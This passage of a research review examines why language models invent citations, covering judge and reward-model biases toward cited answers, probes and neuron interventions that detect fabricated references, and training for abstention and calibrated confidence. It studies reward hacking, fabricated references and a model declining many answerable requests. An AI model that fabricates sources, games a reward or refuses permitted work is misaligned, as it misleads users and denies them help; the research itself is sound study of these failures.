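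The judge mainly rewarded the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers, its preference for the final release almost vanished, at 52 per cent. It had no preference in 856 of these 904 pairs. In the other 48, it favoured the final release 38 times and the base model 10 times, too few to establish much about formatting or plausible names. Naboulsi added this comparison after seeing that the planned one still included pairs in which one answer had a single citation and the other had none.

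The experiment shows that an evaluator who counts sources without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that any evaluator used in training does this. Half of the answers used to train the judge came from post-trained models, and the judge appears to have learned to tell these from base-model answers rather than to recognise what people like. Evidence about what people like has to come from actual raters.

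### What human raters prefer

The best evidence on human preferences comes from a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes cast over seven weeks in spring 2025 in *Search Arena*. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another from the strength of the two language models and from differences between the answers, such as length. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tend to win.

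The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. If two answers were otherwise equal, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would win about 57.1 per cent of votes for supporting citations and about 56.8 per cent for irrelevant ones.

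Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more votes, with a coefficient of 0.334, and they have more room for citations of every kind. Voters didn't consistently favour answers that looked scholarly or thorough. Citing Wikipedia was associated with fewer votes, while citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was associated with more. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better than similar models that didn't, even though they cited fewer sources. These citations came from web searches, so the usual fault was a real page that didn't support the claim. Voters might be less generous to a reference that leads nowhere, since a dead link is easier to notice than an irrelevant page.

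### Model judges and borrowed authority

Developers often replace human raters with models, either by asking a language model to judge answers or by training a reward model. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess when they can't assess a statement. A reward model gave such statements high scores if all the unfamiliar statements in its training data were correct, and low scores if they were all false. If answers with obscure citations mostly got good marks in its training data, a reward model might therefore give a high score to any obscure citation.

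They showed that this matters for training. One reward model was trained on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. These contained facts that the reward model had not learned, so it overrated unfamiliar claims. Another was trained on the output of the base model it was built on. Claims unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote them, and so usually false, which led it to score answers more strictly. The table gives the percentage of true facts in the answers of models trained in each way.

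| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47 | 45 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, with the lenient reward model | 53 | 54 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, with the strict reward model | 64 | 80 |

Even the lenient reward model improved accuracy, so an imperfect reward doesn't necessarily make fabrication worse. The strict one also changed the writing. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the strict reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

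In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) test whether model judges give extra credit for a source, which they call *authority bias*. They add a fake book citation to one of two answers. In their example, they cite page 143 of a non-existent book on decimal comparison for the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. An unbiased judge should give the same verdict with and without the citation.

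Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, attached claims of authority to wrong answers and tested five models as judges. On factual multiple-choice questions, the judges' average accuracy fell from 61 to 47 per cent in mathematics, from 55 to 39 in chemistry, from 68 to 51 in history and from 77 to 66 in psychology. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in chemistry fell from 51 to 20 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed in mathematics, where it had scored 94 per cent. A claim of authority seems to have the most effect when the judge can't reliably answer the question without it, and a reward model is in the same position when it scores an obscure citation.

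However, the same treatment made little difference on pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference. Average accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on one dataset and by 2 on another, and fell by 1 on the remaining two. This weakens the reward account, because these datasets are more like the comparisons used in preference optimisation than exam questions are.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried unsuccessfully to exploit authority bias by adding references to a small model's answers on a popular benchmark, in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline. In one attempt, they added a list of genuine references on the general subject to the end of every answer, and the score fell by 49 per cent. In another, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in a formal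 citation style, and the score fell by 48 per cent. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the citations "unnecessary".

The judge lowered scores more for references that looked like padding than for factual errors. In a related test with another model's answers, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer to make it wrong, and the score fell by only 13 per cent. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 per cent. An invented citation that fits smoothly into an answer might escape the penalty for padding, but the experiment didn't test one.

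Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers plant the citations. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises such insertions as unrealistic. Other tests change several things at once. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a prompt adds fake studies and academic jargon to wrong answers, and the researchers also make the correct answers casual and hedged. A judge that preferred the wrong answers might be responding to the tone rather than the citations.

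There is also evidence that models don't treat citations as a simple mark of quality. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. The models responded to the claims rather than comparing answers. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. With false claims, invented citations reduced errors in three models and increased them in three others. The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference, though one would expect it to matter if models were responding to how authoritative a source looks.

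### The training experiment that would settle it

Nobody has shown that rewards for looking sourced cause models to invent citations. The voters who favoured answers with more citations did not train the models in Naboulsi's study, and such a bias matters only if training exploits it. Naboulsi observed finished checkpoints without changing any reward, and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproved.

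Researchers could test whether the reward causes fabrication by training three copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model on the same prompts, changing only the reward. The first copy would get a bonus for every citation, whether or not it exists. The second would get the bonus only for citations that a program had found in a database, and the third would get no bonus for citing. If fabrication rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause. The test should include questions that neither request nor forbid sources, because citations in those answers would suggest that the model had learned to look well sourced, not just to follow instructions.

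To test the imitation account, researchers could change the example answers instead. Following Kang and colleagues, they could check which cited works the base model can recall and replace the other citations with a statement that the model knows no source. If fabrication then fell while the model still followed other instructions, unfamiliar citations in the examples would be at least part of the cause. Combining the two sets of examples with the three rewards would take six training runs, which would also show whether a reward for citing can bring back fabrication when the examples don't teach it.

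## Signs of doubt inside the model and in its wording

Real and invented citations look alike on the page, so researchers have looked for signs of doubt in a model's answers to repeated questions about one reference, in its internal activity, and in the wording around a claim. The polished form of an invented citation can hide doubt only if there is some in the model.

### Asking who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked six models to name five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, then questioned each model about the titles it had given. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. By this rule, GPT-4 invented 47 per cent of its titles and ChatGPT 60 per cent. Four computer scientists each checked 100 of the GPT-4 labels, and none disagreed with more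 than one.

The researchers asked each model three times who had written a title, in a new session each time so it couldn't see its earlier answers. The same model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100 per cent. The idea comes from advice to detectives to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who saw nothing can both answer "yes", but they are unlikely to invent the same description.

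The model answered yes when asked whether the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one answer, Ran Gelles and two others in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*.

A paper has only one correct author list, so a model that had memorised it should have given the same names each time. These differing answers are therefore stronger evidence of missing knowledge than different papers named for the same topic would be.

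Researchers usually report how well such a score works as an AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen real reference against a randomly chosen invented one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For GPT-4, the overlap between author lists had an AUROC of 0.878. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed, and counting the yeses, did about as well, at 0.887. On ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the question about authors worked better than the yes-or-no question. Neither method was effective on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

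The check fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", and two of its three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The check also wrongly flags real papers as invented when a model has memorised the title but not the authors. That must be common for obscure papers, since models recall co-authors poorly.

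Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can, in this sense, "know" when it is inventing references, and that the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in its training. Their results support the narrower claim that when a model's answers disagree, it had no settled answer, which is a form of low confidence. The disagreement appears only when somebody compares several answers, and a model writing one reference doesn't do that.

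### How a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers a question. The researchers traced how *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a recognisable concept, contribute to an answer. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question, and it pushes the model towards saying it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default.

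When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for a known name activate and suppress its default reply that it doesn't know, so it answers "basketball". Michael Batkin is made up, so nothing suppresses the default, and Claude replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same mechanism can produce a false citation. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper exists, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. The researchers think that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default even though Claude couldn't recall his papers, and that Claude then named a famous paper from his field instead. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous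 researcher who worked on the study, Claude declined to name a paper. It also declined to name one by Karpathy after the researchers suppressed some of the known-answer features.

So the switch depends on whether the name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model remembers the person's papers. If this holds generally, asking for papers by a famous scientist is riskier in one respect than asking for papers by an obscure one, because the model is less likely to decline.

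How generally this mechanism works is uncertain. The researchers traced a few prompts in a simplified copy of one model, then checked the results by intervening on the original. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Other models may have a much weaker default, or none. The open models that Naboulsi tested often supplied citations for works that don't exist, even though there was no familiar title to switch a default off.

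### Probes for each part of a reference

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs of error in a model's activity without first working out how the error arises. Chen and colleagues, who found that authors were the least accurate field across 108,000 references, did this with one of the models they studied, Qwen2.5-32B. They fed finished references back into the model with a tag around each field and recorded the model's activity at every token of that field. They then trained probes on this activity to predict whether the field was correct, and tested each probe on topics left out of its training.

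Within a single field, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92. They scored highest on authors, reaching 0.935 at the best layer, and lowest on years, with 0.79 to 0.83 depending on the layer. One likely reason is that a wrong year is as ordinary a number as the right one, while a wrong set of names is a combination that probably never appeared in the model's training data.

A probe trained on one field was almost useless on the others, scoring 0.46 to 0.59. All the fields of a fabricated reference are wrong together, so if Qwen marked the whole reference as invented in some uniform way, a probe trained on titles should also have detected the mark in the author field. But activity at a name differs in many ways from activity at a number, so a simple probe might fail to transfer even if both contained the same information. When the researchers repeated the test on Mistral Small, probes transferred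 noticeably better between fields, so the separation depends partly on the model.

These probes also read Qwen's activity after the tokens are in place. They show that this activity differs between invented and real author lists, but not whether any sign of invention appears before Qwen generates the first name.

### Turning selected neurons down

Chen and colleagues tested whether the activity that predicts errors also helps cause them. They measured how much each of 1.77 million *neurons*, the small units that make up a model's layers, contributed to its layer's output, and kept those that repeatedly predicted errors in a given field. The number kept ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles. They then had Qwen write about 100 new references under each of several conditions, switching the selected neurons off or multiplying their activity. The table shows the percentage of correct entries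 in each field.

| Field | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons at four times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the title neurons improved titles by 6.5 percentage points, and switching off the author neurons improved authors by 6.2. Years and venues got worse, and DOIs hardly changed, so the claim in the paper's abstract that suppression "improves performance across fields" is overstated. With about 100 references per condition, a gain of six points is only about six references.

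The harm from amplification is much larger, and the researchers treat it as their clearest evidence of a cause, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the score on titles by 16 points, so Qwen's recall seems easy to disturb, and quadrupling the activity of any 224 neurons might do serious damage. The experiment gives some reason to think that the selected neurons contribute to false titles and authors, but it doesn't show that they are "where fake citations are made", the phrase used in the paper's title.

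### A signal for citations, but not for truth

As part of the study of post-training, Naboulsi tested whether the activity that reveals an invented citation is part of a general signal for true and false in the final release of Tülu 3 8B. One probe was trained on about 4,000 true and false statements from a set of common misconceptions and a set of science questions. It scored 0.947 on new statements of the same kind, but 0.434 on citations that the model itself had written.

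This score is indistinguishable from chance, so the fact that it is below 0.5 is not evidence that the probe's predictions were reversed. When Naboulsi shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 20 times, 30 per cent of the retrained probes scored at least as far from 0.5. Choosing another layer didn't help, since no layer scored above 0.528.

Another probe of the same type, trained on 2,294 of the model's own citations, scored 0.886 on 2,293 citations from the model's answers to other questions. The model's activity therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, but a probe for general truthfulness can't detect the difference.

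Naboulsi checked whether the successful probe had merely learned which questions were hard. A measure of difficulty predicted from the same activity scored only 0.522. That measure was crude, because it came from how often the base model had cited anything at all in four answers to the question. It also describes the question and not the work cited. Real citations in a model's answers are likely to be to well-known works, so a probe that had learned to tell familiar names and titles from unfamiliar ones would score well without detecting invention as such. (Naboulsi also had to run the test on a small model with compressed weights, for lack of computing power, so the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model remains undone.)

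### Recall that leads to the wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is drawing on something it learned about the subject, which is different from whether its answer is true. For example, a model that has never read about Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" when completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may write that he was born there. That answer is wrong, since he was born in Honolulu, but it draws on something the model learned about him.

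To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,000 unfinished factual sentences. They then blocked the path that carries information about the subject to the point where the model writes its answer. They called an error *associated* if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and *unassociated* if it changed them less.

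Probes on Llama's internal activity detected unassociated errors well, with scores of 0.91 to 0.93, but scored only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors. The probability of the answer's tokens, which can be measured without a probe, scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones. A score of 0.49 is about chance, so seeing these probabilities would not help a reader tell an associated error from a correct answer.

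Some of this resemblance comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as strongly as correct answers typically do, so the two should look similar inside the model. The study also found that associated errors are fairly common. They made up 16 per cent of Llama's mistakes, and a far larger share of its mistakes about popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 1 per cent of all answers were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent.

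The study tested one-phrase answers rather than references, but its distinction fits the examples above. The false Karpathy paper and the textbook credited to Hillier and Lieberman both follow from strong associations, which is why the textbook passed the consistency check. A page number for a non-existent case is based only on the usual range of page numbers. Probes would probably catch many invented page numbers and obscure co-authors but miss a plausible paper under a famous name. Neither Naboulsi nor Chen and colleagues report their scores separately for famous and obscure names, so nobody has yet confirmed this for citations.

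Guo and Li's theory of limited memory also predicted confident errors, but as a result of too little storage. Here, the model errs because it uses a real association to answer the wrong question.

### Where the signals arise

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found signals that carry over between tasks much better than Naboulsi's truthfulness probe did. They looked for the neurons that best separated trivia questions a model got right ten times out of ten from those it got wrong all ten times. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict errors. In six models, these neurons correctly classified 70 to 84 per cent of new trivia answers and 66 to 76 per cent of answers to biomedical questions.

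The researchers also asked about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On these questions, the selected neurons classified between 72 and 97 per cent of answers correctly in five of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 43 per cent, worse than guessing. In Mistral 7B, randomly chosen neurons classified 81 per cent correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the selected ones, so the information is not confined to a few neurons.

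The difference from Naboulsi's result may lie in the training examples. Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on answers the model had produced itself, while Naboulsi's general probe was trained on statements written by other people. A sign that the model is answering without recall could carry over from trivia to medicine, but it would be of little use for judging whether somebody else's sentence is true. This explanation agrees with Cheang and colleagues, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of training on citations.

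Classifiers trained on the finished assistants also worked above chance on the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning had changed the selected neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues infer that the signal arises in pretraining. This would fit Naboulsi's finding that post-training mainly made the larger models cite more often. It is also compatible with Anthropic's circuit, if pretraining teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones and post-training teaches it to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

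Multiplying the activity of these neurons by up to three made the models more compliant. They more readily accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and helped with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user, and that inventing answers is one result of it. If so, a demand for eight references might affect the same neurons as a false premise does. But they did not test requests for citations, and in some models compliance fell again as the multiplier increased.

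### Answers that stay inside

Sometimes the right answer is detectable inside a model that goes on to write a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this in eight small models with 500 factual questions each. At the point where the model starts its answer, every token gets a score, and the choice between the correct token and its strongest rival depends on the margin:

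margin = score of the correct first token − score of the strongest rival

If the margin is negative, the model writes the rival. The researchers used three methods of reading the activity in the middle layers to test whether the correct token could still be detected there, ranked above wrong answers of the same type. It could in 23 to 42 per cent of failures, depending on the method and the model. A control method trained on random labels gave 10 to 15 per cent, so some of these detections are probably accidental. The three methods also picked out different questions, and agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures.

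When the researchers raised the internal support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers, the model chose that token in 83 to 92 per cent of the cases where it had originally failed. A random change of the same size almost never worked. The full answer was correct in only 30 to 38 per cent of cases, because the model often started correctly and then made a mistake. Researchers need to know the correct answer to make the change, so they can use this method to study errors but not to prevent them.

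The detectable answers were also not close to being output. Ruscio and Thompson paired failures with similar margins, one with the correct token detectable in the middle layers and one without. In all eight models, the correct answer was harder to recover when it was detectable, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

For some questions, a model answered correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another. Copying its internal activity from the successful version into the failing one restored the correct first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, while copying activity from a different question rarely did.

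This helps explain why GPT-4o could often pick out an author list that it failed to produce, as Zhong and colleagues found. References should be even harder to elicit than the short answers in these tests, because the first word of a title narrows the choice very little. The model may therefore invent some references in place of papers it has partly stored. Ruscio and Thompson warn against describing even this partial storage as a belief, because whether an answer counts as detectable depends on the method used to detect it.

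### What the wording gives away

Users can't see this activity, but they can see whether a model writes "I think" or "probably". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hedges reveal. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether the answers were right and how certain they sounded.

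Seventy-five per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge. Only 2 per cent used emphatic words such as "definitely", and the other unhedged answers were plain statements. Most of the right answers were also phrased this way.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 per cent against 40 per cent). The models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. Because hedges were rare, the absence of one is only weak evidence that an answer is right, and the wording as a whole separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

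When a question lacked the crucial detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for complete questions. They hedged 27 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 22 per cent for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 6 per cent of the answers mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed, even though the gap was visible in the question.

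The prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have made hedging rarer than usual. Hedging also varied among the five models, with 61 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers unhedged, compared with 83 per cent of Nemotron 3 Super's. Sadi and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities, so they can't say how many of the unhedged answers came with low confidence inside the model.

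Citations probably reveal even less of a model's doubt, because the usual formats have no place for a "possibly" next to a volume or page number. A model could still express doubt in the surrounding text, and some do so when they decline to give a citation.

### Low confidence without knowledge of inventing

The claim that polish hides low confidence is true of only some invented citations. When a model has learned little about what it cites, it tends to answer repeated questions differently, and probes can often detect the error, yet the citation is as well formed as any other. Most of the invented citations in the tests of recall are probably of this kind, since they concern obscure or recent work. The polish hides no doubt when the model follows a strong but misleading association. Its answers may then be consistent, their probability high, and its internal activity close to that of correct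 recall.

Even in the first case, it doesn't follow that the model knows it is making something up. The probe learned from thousands of examples that researchers had already checked and labelled, which the model didn't have when it wrote the citation. With enough labels, a probe can detect invention from anything that correlates with it, such as rare names, whether or not the model uses the same information. Naboulsi therefore reports only that one can decode fabrication from the model's activity, and rejects the stronger claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

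To show that a model knows a cited work doesn't exist, a study would have to show that the signal represents the work's non-existence and that it affects what the model writes. Anthropic's experiment with Karpathy's name comes closest to showing the effect on writing, because changing the activity turned a false citation into a refusal. But it doesn't show that the signal represents non-existence, because the features respond to how familiar a person is, not to whether that person wrote the paper. Calling such a citation a lie would also require evidence that the model had the correct information available and gave the false reference in order to mislead, and none of these studies tested for that intention.

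## Training models to leave out what they do not know

A model with some internal sign of doubt could leave out a doubtful reference, but doing so would lower its expected score on most tests. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues think this is a main reason why invented answers survive post-training.

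"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details. Developers compare models by such scores, so a model that always guesses looks better than an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. This shows that the tests favour guessing, but not how much they contribute to any particular model's inventions.

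### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the target, t. Suppose a model is 40 per cent confident in a reference and the target is 0.75. A wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The expected score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain and score 0. Under ordinary grading, the expected score for the same reference is +0.4, so the model should give it.

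Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and Kang and colleagues' rewards followed the same rule with a confidence target of 60 per cent. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that each question state the target and that mainstream benchmarks adopt it. They doubt that a few special tests for hallucination can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

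The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues quote results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from the GPT-5 system card (the testing report OpenAI published with the model). The last row below applies the penalty for a target of 0.75, which was not given to the models.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
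| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with 3 points off for each wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it scored far lower when wrong answers were penalized. With that penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini would also have scored higher by answering nothing, because fewer than half of the answers it gave were right.

Models also have a default level of caution when nobody states a confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B is as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence is 38.6 per cent. If the same held for references, Gemma would give a reference more often than not when its confidence in it was 40 per cent. When the researchers did state a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset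 only about a two-thirds-point rise in the threshold.

### Leaving out a single field

The same rule can apply to each part of a reference. Suppose the target is again 0.75, and a model has the following confidence in four fields.

| Field | Confidence | Expected score if given |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 95% | +0.8 |
| First author | 90% | +0.6 |
| Co-authors | 40% | −1.4 |
| First page | 20% | −2.2 |

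Giving all four fields has an expected score of −2.2, compared with +1.4 for giving only the title and the first author, followed by "et al." If the grader marked only complete references, the model would score best by giving nothing, because the chance that all four fields are right is at most 20 per cent. The reader would then lose a title that was probably enough to find the paper.

The fields are not independent, however, and the confidence in every field has to allow for the chance that the title is invented.

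In their test with web search, Rao and Callison-Burch scored nine fields of each reference and counted missing values separately from fabricated ones. They found that 83.6 per cent of fields were correct, 10.1 per cent missing and 1.8 per cent fabricated, and most of the rest were partly correct. Their overall accuracy figure still treats a missing field as an error, and it puts GPT-5 just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 81.4 per cent against 80.4. But Claude left more fields out, and about 6 per cent of its fields contained wrong information, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5. Deducting three points for each field with wrong information and nothing for a blank would put Claude ahead, by about 63 to 57.

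A blank field may reflect common citation practice rather than caution. The models left out a quarter of the journals' issue numbers, which many human authors also omit. A model that leaves many fields blank can also get the others wrong. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave no DOI for 38 of 50 publications, and all 12 DOIs it did give were wrong.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes the closest published method for training this kind of omission. Kang and colleagues had relabelled unfamiliar answers as "I don't know", and HALT extends this to parts of answers. The researchers let a base model answer a question, split the answer into claims, and had a larger model check each claim against a reliable source. For biographies, they deleted the false claims. For mathematics, where each step depends on the last, they replaced everything from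 the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers, which kept only what it had got right.

A single version of Llama 3 70B was trained this way on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and code. After this training, 87 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 51 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only about a quarter of the content a full answer needed, roughly half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning.

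The experiments didn't include references, which would need a mixture of the two editing rules. If the title is false, the whole reference should go, but a false page number can go by itself. Checking would be easier than for biographies, because a bibliographic database has the correct value of nearly every field. (For the biographies, the larger model misjudged about one claim in 35.)

### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

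Reinforcement learning can apply a penalty for wrong answers directly. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, a model maximises its expected reward by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. That 50 per cent threshold is low for a court filing, because a model that followed it perfectly would still give a reference that had a 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

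In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model to handle every target. They put a random t in each prompt and used the t/(1 − t) penalty, but the model abstained about equally often regardless of the value of t.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the sampled answers are wrong and half are abstentions. With a target of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and with a target of 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, both sets become −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal whether an error loses one point or nine.

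He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate the training, so the researchers also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, a small Qwen model went from abstaining on 19 per cent of questions to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68 to 81 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy at the highest target was still below the 90 per cent requested.

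Another approach has the model state its confidence and leaves the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. For a reference with a 40 per cent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 40 per cent gives an average reward of 0.16, while 100 per cent gives −0.2. After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward by averaging the penalty over all possible targets.

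This method improves calibration, but the model still gives its best guess at a page number instead of withholding it. Someone has to read the confidence figure or have a program remove low-confidence answers. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to give a separate confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, which is the nearest equivalent to a confidence for each field of a citation. They had labels only for the final answers, so they used the lowest step confidence as the confidence for the whole solution. The AUROC for telling correct steps from incorrect ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

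### What abstention costs, and where it stops working

Abstaining prevents errors but also loses right answers, so a good method has to abstain mainly where the model would have been wrong. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested this for models that answer from retrieved documents. One 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain declined 395 answerable questions, 43 per cent of which the original model had answered correctly. Other systems answered 66 per cent of the declined questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent of all answerable questions, so the declined questions were hardly more difficult than average. The study concludes that such fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

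Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52 per cent of requests for references, including some that it could presumably have answered correctly.

A filter that discards an ordinary model's least certain answers, using a separate confidence estimate, may produce the same caution without special training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared this approach with TruthRL when both answered equally often. TruthRL made fewer errors, but the researchers attribute its advantage to better answers, not to better choices about when to abstain. The filter also lets a user change how often the model answers, whereas training like TruthRL's fixes one rate.

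Calibration carries over only partly to new topics. Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions about sets of documents, some with the relevant passages removed. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 on questions of that kind, but 0.21 on six other datasets. The 0.21 gap is still much smaller than the 0.46 gap of a model trained only to be correct.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA. Training raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on SimpleQA from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.90 on difficult mathematics problems after training. They take this as proof that calibration is a skill independent of knowledge. But the model got only 6 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right, and its calibration error there was 0.46, so it was still badly overconfident even though it had become better at ranking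 its answers by how likely they were to be right.

The method of He and colleagues also helped least with obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, their small model got about 5 per cent of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline to answer, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell 38 percentage points short of what the prompt requested, averaged over the targets, compared with 39 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. It answered fewer questions, which roughly halved its total penalty, but it could not pick out the few it could answer correctly. The researchers suggest that the model lacks the facts, so a confidence target has few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. Recalling a page number or a co-author of a rarely cited paper is much more like answering a SimpleQA question than solving a mathematics problem.

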